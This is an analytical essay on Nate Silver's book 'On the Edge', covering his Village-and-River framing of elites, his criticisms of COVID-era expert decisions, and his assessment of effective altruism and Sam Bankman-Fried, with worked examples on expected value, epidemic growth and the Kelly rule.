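# Nate Silver's Village and River: COVID, effective altruism and AI risk

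## Who belongs to the Village and the River

In *On the Edge* (2024), a book about people who take calculated risks, the election forecaster Nate Silver calls two rival parts of the American elite the Village and the River. The Village is the liberal establishment of academia, media and government, which Silver sees as cautious and conformist. The River includes analytical, competitive people who are comfortable with risk, such as gamblers, investors and tech founders. It also includes two smaller movements, the rationalists and effective altruism (EA). The rationalists are a community, largely online and in the San Francisco Bay Area, that is devoted to better reasoning and has long worried about AI. Effective altruists use evidence and calculation to find where money and work do the most good. Silver treats experts' conduct during COVID as evidence of the Village's faults, and he judges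 EA and the risk from AI by the River's standards.

Silver counts himself a Riverian. He played poker for a living from 2004 to 2007, until a law Congress passed in late 2006 cut off payments to online poker sites and games became scarce. He writes that he wanted the people responsible to lose their jobs too, and his new interest in politics led him to start the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight in 2008. He left it in 2023 and has since published his election model in a newsletter, Silver Bulletin. Shortly before *On the Edge* came out, he became an adviser to Polymarket, which runs markets where people bet on elections and other events.

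The book is 559 pages long and draws on interviews with nearly 200 people. Its first half covers poker, sports betting and casinos. The second half moves to venture capital, cryptocurrency, the fraudster Sam Bankman-Fried, effective altruism and AI. Greg Fournier notes in National Review's *Nate Silver’s Latest Doesn’t Glitter* (2024) that Silver brought his editor three separate ideas, on gambling, game theory and AI, and ended up using all of them. The Village and the River are meant to connect this material. In *Book Review*, a long and friendly reading, Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who once worked in sports betting, calls the scheme a "fake framework" of the kind every such book needs, though he is convinced that the River is real.

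### What puts someone in each group

In the book, Silver's Village includes government employees, a large share of journalists and some academics, though he thinks more quantitative fields, such as economics, may be an exception. Villagers' politics are "distinctly left-of-center" and tied to the Democratic Party. Silver defines the Village more loosely in interviews. In *Nate Silver, On The Edge*, he described it to Walt Hickey, a former colleague, as an East Coast establishment that decides by consensus and throws out people who say the wrong thing. He gave Harvard and the New York Times as examples and added that the Village includes the government, particularly when a Democrat is in office.

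Silver defines the River more by how people think than by where they work. It ranges from low-stakes poker professionals to billionaire venture capitalists, and he calls it "a way of thinking and a mode of life". In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Silver sorts Riverians' traits into two clusters. The cognitive cluster includes analytical and abstract reasoning, which means looking for general rules in what one observes and building models from them. The personality cluster includes competitiveness, a desire to beat the market, and enough risk tolerance to go against the crowd. Silver writes that most Riverians are neither rich nor powerful, but that rich and powerful people are disproportionately likely to be Riverians.

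Decoupling also belongs to the cognitive cluster. It means judging a question apart from its social and political context or, as Silver put it to Hickey, separating the art from the artist. In one of his examples, a person who decouples can object to the views of Chick-fil-A's chief executive on gay marriage and still say that the restaurant chain makes a good chicken sandwich. A commenter on statistician Andrew Gelman's review, *Uncertainty is unpleasant and we work hard to talk it away* (2024), recalled this example from a podcast with Ezra Klein. In a passage that appears in The Daily Economy's *Village and River at the Poker Table*, Silver writes that people on the American left tend to add context instead, asking who is speaking and where an idea came from.

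Riverians also reason in terms of expected value (EV), the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. *The Bookmaker*, a hostile essay by Leif Weatherby and Ben Recht (2024) for The Point, gives the example of a coin flip that pays $4 on heads and costs $2 on tails. Its expected value is 0.5 × $4 − 0.5 × $2 = $1, so a Riverian takes the bet and would take it again after losing. A bet that loses most of the time can still be worth making if the rare win is large enough.

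That last property explains why the 2016 presidential election matters so much to Silver. FiveThirtyEight gave Donald Trump a 29 percent chance, while the Huffington Post gave him about 2 percent. Weatherby and Recht imagine a wager that pays $500 if Trump wins and costs $100 if he loses. Its expected value is a loss of $88 at 2 percent but a gain of $74 at 29 percent, even though the forecaster still thinks Trump will probably lose. After the election some people were furious with Silver for a forecast that had favoured Hillary Clinton, and others thanked him for a winning bet. He writes that the reaction became a "litmus test" for who in his life belonged to the tribe.

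Weatherby and Recht reply that this defence of the forecast is about profit, not accuracy, and that Silver didn't predict that Trump would win. But profit and accuracy seem to be connected, because someone who keeps beating the market's odds over many bets must have probabilities closer to the real frequencies than the market's. It takes many bets to show this, though, and 2016 was only one election.

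### What each side holds against the other

Silver writes that the Village and the River compete for power and influence. He dates the open break between Silicon Valley and the Village to 2016, when, as he puts it, everyone got really mad at each other. Part of the conflict is over regulation, because Washington wants to regulate technology companies and their owners oppose it. Tech leaders also blame the Village for their employees' politics.

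The Riverians' main charge is that Villagers' claims to academic, scientific and journalistic authority have become "increasingly hard to separate from Democratic political partisanship", a complaint that COVID sharpened. They distrust parties because a party bundles positions on dozens of unrelated issues, and loyalty to the bundle replaces analysis. They also treat free speech as a cultural norm as well as a legal right, and think the Village punishes dissent. Silver makes the same complaint about politicians in a passage that National Review quotes. He thinks they take victory as proof of righteousness, when it may have depended on the inflation rate or a badly designed ballot.

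Villagers answer that Riverians are naive. They think Trump's Republican Party has features of a fascist movement, and that people who keep stopping to argue over abstractions weaken the opposition to it. They also doubt that Riverians risk much. According to The Daily Economy's summary of the book, Villagers see a game tilted towards people who already have high social status and don't notice their advantage.

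Silver grants a good deal of this. He told Hickey that each side's critique of the other is "mostly true", and he sharply criticised his own side in that interview. He said leading venture capital firms see the best founders first, spread their money over many bets and are "never going to have a bad year", so he isn't sure they take much risk. He also said that they neglect women and minority founders, and that success has made Riverians overconfident about subjects far outside their expertise, above all politics. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation close to effective altruism, he traced part of this to "winners' tilt". Tilt is the poker term for playing emotionally in a way that costs expected value. Players usually connect it with losing, but Silver thinks winning two contrarian bets can do as much harm, and he named Elon Musk and Peter Thiel as examples.

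### Objections to the division

Most people are in neither group. Weatherby and Recht observe that the map in Silver's first chapter has no autoworkers, librarians, schoolteachers or farmers on it. Silver can fairly answer that he never meant to sort the whole population, since he described the groups to Hickey as two rival elites of perhaps half a percent each. But that answer doesn't explain the absence of powerful Republicans, who are surely part of the elite. Silver places Trump in neither camp. National Review's Fournier asks where J. D. Vance, Mitch McConnell and Ron DeSantis belong, as well as the Republicans who passed the law that ended Silver's poker career.

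Reviewers have proposed additional groups for people whom Silver's division leaves out. Gelman proposes the Fort, for people who are as risk-averse as Villagers but sit on the political right. He puts Senator Ted Cruz and Justice Samuel Alito there, and remarks that the Supreme Court's Republican appointees have had about the most risk-averse careers imaginable. Mowshowitz proposes the Wilderness, for the Village's natural enemies. These include Trump's supporters, most of whom find talk of probabilities as alien as Villagers do, and people whom the Village has cast out and who then adopt the whole set of opposing views. His example is Musk, whom he regards as a Riverian who ended up there. He adds that the Fort and the Wilderness are different groups, and that most people belong to none of the four.

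One possible repair needs no new names. According to another commenter on Gelman's blog, Silver and Klein agreed in their podcast that the Village is really the whole establishment, so it included George W. Bush's White House but may not have included Trump's. That would account for McConnell. Gelman responds that the category then stops being about risk, and I find this objection hard to answer. Cruz's turn against the establishment was a political calculation and didn't mean he had started thinking in expected values. Silver's original scheme treats two separate questions, how people handle risk and which party they favour, as one, so it has no place for people whose approach to risk doesn't match the party he associates with it.

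Another complaint is that "the River" is a flattering name for Silver's friends. Weatherby and Recht argue that the real winners in this world are the casino owners, who take no risk because the odds guarantee their profit, but that Silver presents the gamblers as heroes. They call his job at Polymarket a conflict of interest because his forecasts can move prices there. They also trace "the Village" to Eric Alterman, a columnist at The Nation, and to the progressive blogs of the Bush years, whose writers used it to mock establishment centrists. Silver started out on one of those blogs. Gelman, who liked the book, makes the milder criticism that scams may matter as much to the River as corruption does to the Village, and that Silver doesn't explore them enough. Silver interviewed a Caesars executive known for getting large sums out of gambling addicts, but the subject didn't come up.

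Some of this is unfair to Silver. Weatherby and Recht write that no amount of evidence could persuade him that products built to exploit gamblers are bad. Yet in July 2024 he said in Conversations with Tyler's *Nate Silver on Risk-takers, Politicians, and Poker Players* that as "gambling czar" he would probably ban slot machines, because their makers design them to be addictive. His remarks on venture capital also concede much of the point about the house. Not all readers come away with a flattering picture, either. In *The Village and the River*, Richard Hanania (2024) sums up Villagers as conformist but "somewhat responsible" and Riverians as likelier to achieve great things or destroy the world. Still, the Polymarket job does give Silver a vested interest, which matters when he praises betting as a test of who is right.

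The most important objection to how Silver uses the division is that membership is loosely defined. Even sympathetic readers disagree about the River's defining trait. The review from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, defines it as extreme risk neutrality (caring about expected value and ignoring how widely the outcomes might vary) or even a taste for risk. It places members on a scale from degenerate gamblers and con artists up to tech founders. Mowshowitz says that a Riverian can be averse to risk as long as they calculate. In *Book review* (2024), Peter McCluskey, a stock market investor who recognises the River as his own tribe, wants to play down the risk-taking. Gelman, a professor, is pretty sure that he belongs to the River too.

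In the book's introduction, Silver gives an example that complicates his own division between the Village and the River. Ezekiel Emanuel, a doctor who served on President Biden's COVID advisory board, wrote in 2022 that he avoided eating indoors at restaurants for fear of long COVID, and in the same article boasted of riding a motorcycle. Silver calls this an "insane pair of risk preferences", and he acknowledges that researchers disagree about how far people have a general appetite for risk. If people mostly lack one, the same person can be as cautious as a Villager about one risk and as willing as a Riverian to take another.

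McCluskey writes that tribes always bundle some unrelated beliefs, and he recommends against looking for a more rigorous account than the list of traits. This works as a defence of the River's existence, because a group of people can be real without having a clear boundary. McCluskey is also a decent witness that this group is real, since he says he can confirm, partly from experience, that at least 95 percent of the book is correct.

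The distinction between Village and River works less well when Silver blames the Village for something. An epidemiologist at a state university who advises the government and spends the day building quantitative models is a Villager by employer but a Riverian by habit of mind, and Silver's tentative exemption for quantitative fields doesn't settle where this person belongs. If a reader then assigns the scientists who reasoned well in the pandemic to the River and those who reasoned badly to the Village, the Village will have reasoned badly by definition, and nothing that happened in 2020 could count as evidence for or against Silver's criticism.

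## What COVID is supposed to show about experts

Silver has made several charges about the pandemic that are specific enough to check, but few of them are in *On the Edge*. He told Hickey that he had planned a COVID chapter but cut it to about a page and a half. He said he did this partly because nobody wants to talk about COVID any more, and partly because the rest of the book is about people as well as ideas. Most of the charges come from his September 2024 interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, and the others from podcasts and social media.

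The COVID material in the book's introduction, which accompanies WBUR's *Nate Silver talks risk in his new book 'On the Edge'* (2024), is mostly about appetite for risk. It begins with a Florida poker tournament in April 2021 that drew 2,482 players, almost twice as many as in 2019. American casinos won $4.6 billion that month, 26 percent more than two years earlier, while some schools were still closed. Silver writes that COVID made people's risk preferences public and left them with "expert guidance that changed constantly", but he doesn't say in the introduction which guidance was wrong.

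### Costs without a counter

News channels ran tickers of cases and deaths but, as Silver pointed out to 80,000 Hours, not of the unhappiness of isolation or lost years of education. He thinks people gave too little weight to what they couldn't count. He raised this when Wiblin asked whether Sam Bankman-Fried's downfall should discredit expected-value reasoning, so he meant it as a warning to people who calculate. If they leave out a cost because nobody has measured it, they in effect set it to zero. The warning applies to the River at least as much as to the Village.

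School closures affected more than 50 million American students, and test scores eventually provided a measure of the lost schooling. Between 2019 and 2022, average maths scores on the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a federal test, fell by 5 points among fourth-graders and 8 points among eighth-graders, the largest drops since that series began in 1990. Reading scores fell by 3 points in both grades. Dan Goldhaber, Thomas Kane and colleagues, who studied 2.1 million students, found in 2022 that remote teaching was a primary cause of widening gaps between richer and poorer schools. In maths, the gaps didn't widen where schools had stayed open. But scores also fell in states that reopened early, so closures can't explain the whole decline.

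Silver returned to the subject in July 2025, when he interviewed the journalist David Zweig for Risky Business' *Why did COVID Decision-Making Go So Wrong?* (2025). They discussed why American schools stayed shut as schools in other countries reopened. According to Pushkin, which produces the podcast, they also discussed political polarisation and the failure of COVID models. Zweig's book, *An Abundance of Caution*, makes a stronger charge than the one about the missing ticker. According to New Books Network's summary, Zweig shows eminent health officials and prize-winning journalists repeatedly making fundamental errors in assessing evidence. Denmark had reopened its primary schools in April 2020, so by that autumn American officials had some evidence about the risks of reopening, though nobody had yet counted the harms of keeping schools shut.

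The effect of the closures is harder to determine. The political scientists Stephen Macedo and Frances Lee compared American states in *In Covid's Wake* (2025). Lee says in Undark's *Did Scientists and the Media Get Covid All Wrong?* (2025) that the two can't conclude that restrictions brought a systematic benefit, but also can't say that restrictions had no effect. The link between vaccination and mortality was clearer. Macedo and Lee found that differences in vaccination rates account for 47 percent of the variation in COVID mortality between states, according to the Claremont Review of Books.

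The biologist Joshua Weitz objects to the book's premise. In *Revisionism in the Wake of Covid*, he estimates that lower infection rates in 2020 and vaccines in 2021 together saved at least a million American lives. The two findings are compatible. If frightened people stayed home in every state, whatever their governor ordered, staying home could have saved many lives without making much difference in a comparison of state policies. Such a comparison also has only fifty data points, and the states differ in age, density and health.

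In posts that The Daily Wire quotes, Silver wrote that it is hard to prove, but that most of the evidence suggests extended closures were bad on utilitarian grounds, and that they were also bad for civil liberties. That is about as strong a conclusion as this evidence supports. He had been less careful earlier, when he compared school closures to the Iraq war. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Silver's gold, an ongoing series* (2022) attacks him for that comparison, arguing that closing schools meant weighing enormous costs against enormous benefits under extreme uncertainty, which is how Silver usually wants people to think about a decision.

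### Herd immunity

A population has herd immunity when enough people are immune that the reproduction number (R), the average number of people each case infects, is below one. If R is 2.5 when nobody is immune, the threshold is 1 − 1/2.5, or 60 percent of the population. Silver told 80,000 Hours that he was disturbed by how stigmatised discussion of the idea became.

Silver's criticism of the experts has some basis. In October 2020 three academics published the Great Barrington Declaration, which proposed letting the virus spread among people at low risk while protecting the old. Francis Collins, the director of the National Institutes of Health, emailed his colleague Anthony Fauci to ask for a "quick and devastating published take down". The next month Stanford's faculty censured Scott Atlas, a Trump adviser sympathetic to the idea. Wink's reading notes on the pandemic describe Atlas's criticisms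 as fact-based.

The taboo wasn't total, though. In April 2020 Silver calmly discussed Sweden's "so-called herd immunity strategy" on Lemonada Media's *What Do We Really Know?*, a podcast whose host, Andy Slavitt, later joined President Biden's COVID team. Critics also had good reasons to dislike the proposal. If 60 percent of 330 million Americans had caught the virus and 0.5 percent of those had died, about a million people would have died. The immunity also didn't last, since people caught COVID again.

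Some of the dissenters were also badly wrong. In *Stanford medical school professor misrepresents what I wrote* (2024), Gelman recalls that Richard Epstein, a law professor at Stanford's Hoover Institution, predicted at most 500 American deaths and later raised the figure to 5,000. More than 1.2 million Americans died. A profession needs some way to ignore forecasts like Epstein's. A taboo provides one, but it also shuts out people who have thought about the problem and might be partly right.

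### Who got the vaccine first

Silver says British officials looked at how steeply the risk of death rises with age, vaccinated the 95-year-olds first and worked down. He says the Americans built a "complicated framework" to balance equity against utility, which he told 80,000 Hours "didn't really make any sense".

The British vaccine priority list was ordered mostly, but not purely, by age. The Joint Committee on Vaccination and Immunisation (JCVI) put residents of care homes for older people and the staff who looked after them first, followed by people over 80 and frontline health and social care workers. The list then moved down in five-year steps to age 50, also including people whose medical conditions put them at high risk along the way.

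The American list, drawn up by the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), began similarly, with health workers and residents of long-term care homes. It differed mainly in the second phase, where ACIP put people aged 75 and over alongside about 30 million frontline essential workers, such as police officers and grocery staff. ACIP left people aged 65 to 74 for the third phase, so a 30-year-old grocery worker came before a 74-year-old.

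This is hard to defend on a simple expected-value calculation. In 2020 Andrew Levin and colleagues estimated that COVID killed about 0.01 percent of infected 25-year-olds and 4.6 percent of infected 75-year-olds. At those rates, preventing 10,000 infections would save one life among 25-year-olds and 460 among 75-year-olds. A young worker would need to be hundreds of times more likely to catch the virus for the direct benefits to be equal. Vaccinating workers might also have protected other people by slowing transmission, but by December 2020 the trials had mainly shown that the vaccines prevented illness. ACIP listed reducing health inequities among its principles, so Silver is right that equity affected the order.

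The harm is harder to establish. States could ignore ACIP's list, and Florida offered vaccines to everyone over 65 before the end of December. By mid-January the federal government was urging every state to do the same. The comparison with Britain is also evidence against ACIP more than against experts in general. The JCVI, a committee of academics and doctors that advises the government, is about the closest British equivalent of the Village, and it produced roughly the list that Silver wanted.

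### Experts and politics

Silver's broadest charge is that politics distorted what experts said. He describes this as a game-theory equilibrium, in which no one gains by changing strategy, given what everyone else is doing. He told 80,000 Hours that American academics want to offer impartial expertise but also want to keep Trump from winning. If an academic gains allies by slanting a finding to suit colleagues' politics, and those who notice would lose friends by objecting, then nobody objects and the slanting continues. Silver concludes that in a movement that tolerates intellectual dishonesty, "intellectually dishonest people will gain stature".

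The mechanism could work, but only if scientists gain more from slanting the evidence than they lose by getting caught. Scientists also build careers by showing that their rivals are wrong, which counteracts that incentive. Silver was speaking about academia in general and gave no COVID example at that point. He added that he wasn't explaining it well enough.

A good example is the open letter that more than a thousand health professionals signed in June 2020, after months of telling people to avoid crowds. They supported the protests against racism and wrote that this shouldn't be taken as approval of other gatherings, especially protests against stay-at-home orders. They may have sincerely believed that protesting racism was worth the risk, but that was a political judgement, and their expertise in infectious disease gave them no special authority to make it. Silver's posts in The Daily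 Wire were about similarly inconsistent rules, which shut churches while museums and shops stayed open.

Other episodes fit the theory less well. The Claremont Review of Books recounts that Fauci, the Surgeon General and the World Health Organization all advised the public against masks in February and March 2020. Masks were not yet a partisan cause when they later reversed themselves, so a wish to help Democrats explains neither position. School closures fit the theory only in part. Governments across the political spectrum closed schools that March, but in the United States Democratic areas tended to keep them shut for longer.

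Silver has also made an accusation that he hasn't proved. Scene Wiki's *Nate Silver* includes a note from the blog Astral Codex Ten that he and the economists Tyler Cowen and Garett Jones had backed the claim that the public health establishment deliberately delayed the vaccine by a month so that it wouldn't help Trump before the election. The blogger hadn't checked whether officials had political motives. In October 2020 the Food and Drug Administration did ask manufacturers for about two months of safety data after the final dose, which made approval before the election nearly impossible. But Trump was publicly demanding a vaccine by then, and regulators could reasonably fear that people would refuse one that looked rushed, so evidence of a delay doesn't by itself show a political motive.

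His critics have accused him of giving opinions without evidence too. In July 2021 he tweeted that vaccinated people could choose to live however they wanted under COVID. Rayne, in *This Is Bullshit*, replied that he had offered no data, and cited reports of an internal government memo according to which vaccinated people who caught the Delta variant might spread it as easily as the unvaccinated. Rayne, who has an autoimmune disorder, had a point, since some of the risk that Silver treated as a private choice fell on other people. But the memo concerned vaccinated people who were already infected, and vaccination also made infection less likely. Silver, who calls himself an "epistemic trespasser", told Hickey that what matters is being right and being able to prove it, but his tweet offered no proof.

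### Raise or fold

The book makes one argument about pandemic strategy. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, Silver writes that the world might have done better to treat COVID as a "raise-or-fold situation". A poker player who raises may win at once because the opponent gives up, and a player who folds loses nothing more. A player who only calls pays to stay in the hand and gets neither advantage. Silver thinks New Zealand raised and Sweden folded, and that both did better than the many countries that compromised. Mowshowitz agrees about the period before vaccines, and adds that countries also carried out their plans badly.

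Wiblin came to a similar view from epidemiology, and put it to Silver as a criticism. He thinks a government should either accept mass infection or hold R at about 0.9 with as little disruption as possible, because almost everyone soon catches the virus when R is above 1 and almost nobody does when it is below 1. He said people used to economics wrongly assume that governments should have relaxed restrictions somewhat and accepted somewhat more spread. Silver agreed that the middle-ground policies were the worst. If they were, he can't also assume that slightly looser restrictions would have been an improvement. Reopening schools, for example, would have made sense only as part of a less disruptive way to keep R below 1, or as part of giving up on that goal.

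The arithmetic supports part of Wiblin's argument. If 1,000 people are infected, after ten generations (about fifty days) there are 1,000 × 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2,594 new cases per generation at R = 1.1 and 1,000 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 349 at R = 0.9. A small change in how much people mix therefore makes a sevenfold difference in new cases.

But an epidemic can end before everyone is infected, even if R is above 1. Let z be the share of the population that has caught the virus by the time the epidemic ends. If each infected person passes the virus to R people chosen at random, the average person is exposed Rz times, and the chance of escaping every exposure is exp(−Rz). The share who escape is also 1 − z, which gives the standard final-size equation, z = 1 − exp(−Rz). The solution is about 18 percent at R = 1.1, 58 percent at 1.5 and 94 percent at 3. So a policy that lowers R from 1.5 to 1.1 spares about 40 percent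 of the population from infection, even though it leaves R above 1.

However, the policy has to last. If the virus would spread at R = 3 without restrictions and a government lifts them after 18 percent of people have become immune, R jumps to about 2.5 and a second epidemic begins. In 2020, though, a vaccine was on its way. At R = 1.1, going from 1,000 new cases per generation to a million takes about 72 generations, or roughly a year at five days each. At R = 1.5, it takes 17 generations, or about twelve weeks. Holding R slightly above 1 could therefore have postponed most infections until people had vaccines, although a fairly small lapse would have lost most of that time. Wiblin himself suggested that about half of people had been exposed by the time vaccines arrived, which would mean that the countries that muddled through still kept the other half from being exposed before then.

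The equation is crude because it assumes that people mix at random, that R changes only as people become immune, and that immunity is permanent. Silver noted in the interview that reinfection complicates this. A bigger problem for both men's arguments may be that governments don't choose R directly. People stay at home when hospitals fill up and go out again when cases fall, which tends to push R back towards 1 whatever the official strategy is.

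The evidence from particular countries is also weaker than the poker analogy suggests. New Zealand did very well, and Astral Codex Ten's *Lockdown Effectiveness* credits border closures and an early, very strict lockdown, which cut cases to a number that contact tracers could handle. But Silver acknowledges that New Zealand is a remote island country, and he says it had no cases yet when it closed the border. Sweden didn't really fold, since it banned gatherings of more than 50 people and moved older pupils to remote lessons. By May 2020 it had recorded 28.88 COVID deaths per 100,000 people, compared with 8.73 in Denmark, 4.57 in Finland and 4.06 in Norway, according to GZERO Media (2020). That December Sweden's king said the country had failed, and the prime minister agreed, according to the introduction to *Failed COVID Strategy Leaves Sweden Deeply Divided*, a repost of Peroni (2021).

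Sweden looks better over a longer period. A 2021 column in Scoop put its excess deaths since the pandemic began at close to zero, and later tallies placed them among the lowest in Europe. But its neighbours still don't fit Silver's theory well. They imposed restrictions early, reopened schools within weeks or months and never sealed themselves off as New Zealand did. Their approach looks like a compromise, and it saved lives in the first year.

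Silver himself gave the best reason for caution in April 2020. He told Lemonada Media that Belgium, with conventional shutdowns, had a considerably higher death rate than Sweden. If, say, 30 percent of a country's result came from policy, 40 percent from fixed conditions such as density and 30 percent from luck, he said, people would draw many wrong conclusions in both directions. Four years later he based a general rule largely on New Zealand and Sweden. He also suggested to Wiblin that small countries with high social trust coped better than large, diverse democracies such as the United States, Britain, India and Brazil. That would explain why both countries succeeded, without the rule about raising or folding.

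Britain's public inquiry into the pandemic both supports and complicates Silver's case. In 2024 it criticised "groupthink" among the advisers who had prepared the country for the wrong kind of pandemic, which is close to his complaint about the Village. But its November 2025 report on the government's decisions described the response as "too little, too late". Based on modelling, it found that locking down a week earlier, on 16 March 2020, would have cut deaths in England's first wave by 48 percent, or about 23,000. It also found that Britain might have avoided a lockdown if ministers had brought in milder measures sooner. Someone who favours raising could welcome the first finding. The second is harder to fit with raise or fold, because it means that a moderate policy might have worked if it had started early enough.

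## How Silver judges effective altruism

Silver complained that officials avoided putting numbers on painful trade-offs during the pandemic. Effective altruists insist on quantifying such trade-offs, which is the main reason he places them in the River. He said in 2024 on Mindscape, the physicist Sean Carroll's podcast, that they approach hard problems with expected value and probability, and share a nerdy vocabulary with poker players and investors.

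The book includes the story of Dakota, a dog that ran into the New York subway about an hour before rush hour. Transit officials could protect the dog or keep the F train running, and they stopped the train. Either choice implied a judgment about how much delay to commuters a dog's life was worth, and one of those commuters might have been an emergency worker on the way to a hospital. Silver told 80,000 Hours that governments should make such calculations openly and more often, within limits set by individual rights. He gave the American vaccine order as an example of what happens when they don't.

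He also thinks effective altruists have done a great deal of good. He says mosquito nets can save a life for about $5,000, and guesses that a dollar spent on them does roughly 100,000 times as much good as a dollar given to Harvard's endowment. He sees the movement's influence in the rigour of billionaire donors such as Bill Gates, although Gates's foundation is about a decade older than the movement.

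Silver feels more at home with rationalists than with effective altruists. He described effective altruism to Carroll as a "brand name" created by two Oxford philosophers, William MacAskill and Toby Ord, and its members as prim, proper and clustered at elite universities. Rationalists use the same tools, but they may only want to make a better trade or settle an interesting question, and they worry less about giving offence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, perhaps the most influential rationalist, never finished high school. Wiblin thought the contrast was partly real, but a friend of his questioned the description of effective altruists as reserved and careful about their image.

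Effective altruists fit the River imperfectly. Silver conceded to the economist Tyler Cowen on Conversations with Tyler that they have the analytical skills but are less competitive than others in the River. Most of his criticism of them concerns this difference in personality.

### Models that nobody bets on

Silver thinks effective altruists learn less about the limits of their models than poker players do, because they have less at stake personally. A poker player with a bad model loses money and so discovers the problem. In his view, people begin with a guess they admit is rough and later forget that it was rough. He mentions attempts to compare animals' welfare by counting neurons, which would make an elephant worth more than a person. He also warns that the easy gains run out. When the remaining options are only slightly better than doing nothing, a small error in the model can make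 a bad bet look good.

This criticism applies less to charity than to forecasts about the distant future. Researchers can run trials of mosquito nets but not of human extinction, and Silver calls the effectiveness of a charity a reasonably tractable problem. Olvera (2026), in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, cites an estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell that it has saved about 340,000 lives. That estimate also comes from a model, but one based on a lot of data. Even on long-range forecasts, Silver credits effective altruists and rationalists with seeing the importance of AI long before most people did. Dylan Matthews makes a similar defence in *The AI people have been right a lot*. He is a former sceptic, though he now works for the movement's largest funder.

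By late 2026 it was harder to say that effective altruists had little at stake. Connor Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement has grown too close to AI companies. If he is right, its members have acquired the wrong kind of stake. Unlike a gambler, who profits from being accurate, someone with a financial interest in an AI company profits when the company grows, whether or not their forecast of the danger was correct.

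### Trusting Sam Bankman-Fried

Silver also thinks effective altruists trust people too easily, citing Sam Bankman-Fried as evidence. Bankman-Fried founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and the trading firm Alameda, and became perhaps the movement's most important donor. FTX collapsed in November 2022. He is serving 25 years in prison for illegally using deposits to play the financial markets, as the Cato Institute review puts it. In his book, Silver quotes the prominent rationalist Oliver Habryka, who said effective altruism in 2022 felt like "the world's biggest trust bubble".

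The blogger Scott Alexander and others have answered that nobody could have foreseen a once-in-a-generation fraud. Silver replies that people who specialise in assessing risk should have assessed the risk to their own movement. There were signs, since several early colleagues had left Alameda unhappy and Bankman-Fried talked openly about risking ruin. But the venture capital firm Sequoia, which had a great deal of money at stake, also praised him. Silver explained this to Cowen as a bystander problem, in which everyone assumed that somebody else had checked. If so, having more at stake doesn't prevent misplaced trust, and Silver's first two criticisms support each other less than they seem to.

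Silver spoke to Bankman-Fried five or six times, before, during and after the bankruptcy. Bankman-Fried had told Cowen that he would accept a 50 percent chance of destroying the world for a 50 percent chance of making it slightly more than twice as good, and that he would keep taking that bet. Wiblin had assumed this was the sort of thing people say in philosophy seminars, but Silver thinks Bankman-Fried meant it. In his conversations with Silver, Bankman-Fried spoke consistently and almost proudly about his risk of ruin, and said that anyone unwilling to ruin themselves was doing something wrong.

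### How a good bet leads to ruin

A gambler who bets at even odds on a coin that lands in their favour 60 percent of the time gets back an average of $1.20 for each dollar staked. If they stake everything ten times in a row, their expected final bankroll is 1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2 times the original. But they must win all ten bets to have anything left, which has a probability of 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 percent. The average is large only because the rare gambler who wins every bet finishes with 1,024 times the original stake. With more rounds, the average keeps growing while the chance of having any money left shrinks towards zero.

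The Kelly rule avoids this by limiting the size of each bet. Let p be the chance of winning, b the profit per dollar staked, and f the fraction of the bankroll that the gambler stakes. A win multiplies the bankroll by 1 + bf and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f, so over many bets the growth rate depends on

p log(1 + bf) + (1 − p) log(1 − f).

Setting the derivative with respect to f to zero gives f = p − (1 − p)/b. Here f is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so the gambler bets 20 percent of the current bankroll each time. After ten bets the expected bankroll is only 1.48 times the original, but nobody is broke, and a gambler with the typical six wins and four losses is 22 percent ahead.

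Bankman-Fried considered the Kelly rule for sizing bets too cautious. Silver told Carroll that most gamblers find it too aggressive, because the losing streaks upset them and they start making bad decisions. Someone who follows the rule in full has roughly an even chance of seeing their bankroll fall by half at some point.

Bankman-Fried justified ignoring the rule by saying he would give his money away, so the second $100 billion was worth as much to him as the first. Wiblin pointed out that this is implausible even for an altruist. A billion dollars pays for much of the useful work on neglected causes, and someone with ten billion would struggle to find more to fund. A person who maximised the expected good done with the money, rather than the expected amount of money, would have been far more careful.

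That answer doesn't work for the coin flip with the world. The prize is already measured in goodness, so it has no diminishing returns, and nobody can stake only 2 percent of the world. Anyone who refuses the bet must say that the average isn't all that matters. Silver appears willing to say so. He told Carroll that expected value is a good standard for decisions people make hundreds of times, but that people can reasonably differ in how much risk they accept in one-off choices. This is close to the view of Lara Buchak, a philosopher he quotes in the book, who thinks a rational person may give extra weight to the worst outcomes.

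### What went wrong with him

Silver thinks Bankman-Fried was bad at maximising expected value and badly underestimated the risk of another Bitcoin crash. A few months before the trial, Silver asked him whether he would take a plea deal of two years in prison, and Bankman-Fried said he would have to think about it. Given the 25-year sentence he eventually received, going to trial would have meant fewer expected years in prison only if his chance of acquittal was above 92 percent. Silver also suspects that Bankman-Fried was self-destructive. Tara Mac Aulay, who co-founded Alameda with him, recalled him confiding that prison didn't seem so bad because he felt little pleasure anyway. He had also surrounded himself in the Bahamas with believers who rarely challenged him.

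Wiblin suggested instead that Bankman-Fried had the wrong values, and that his calculations should have included a massive penalty for stealing the money. This explains the crime better than Silver's diagnosis, because someone who merely misjudges Bitcoin can lose their own fortune without touching their customers' money. But if the penalty is large enough to prevent theft whatever the expected gain, it works as a fixed rule. In defending expected value, Wiblin therefore concedes that some acts should be ruled out before the calculation starts.

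The Kelly rule doesn't protect the customers either, only the person placing the bet. Dave Karpf complains in his Foreign Policy review that the book lacks any notion of systemic risk, and FTX is a good example of what he means. Silver did tell Fortune that a Riverian failing this badly with a crypto exchange should make people worry about those building AI.

Mowshowitz objects that the book makes Bankman-Fried look more central to the River, and especially to effective altruism, than he was. The Cato review shows how a reader can get this impression, since it treats Bankman-Fried's story as a critique of the philosophy of Peter Singer and MacAskill. Bankman-Fried was central to the movement's funding, and Silver is right that its leaders should have worried about depending on him. But he contributed much less to its ideas, and his conduct is weak evidence about whether they are true.

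### Altruists among competitors

Silver's most unusual criticism comes from game theory. He thinks people who help strangers without favouring their own side will eventually lose to people who compete harder. He compares this to a football match between a team that trains to win and one that just wants to have fun and include everyone.

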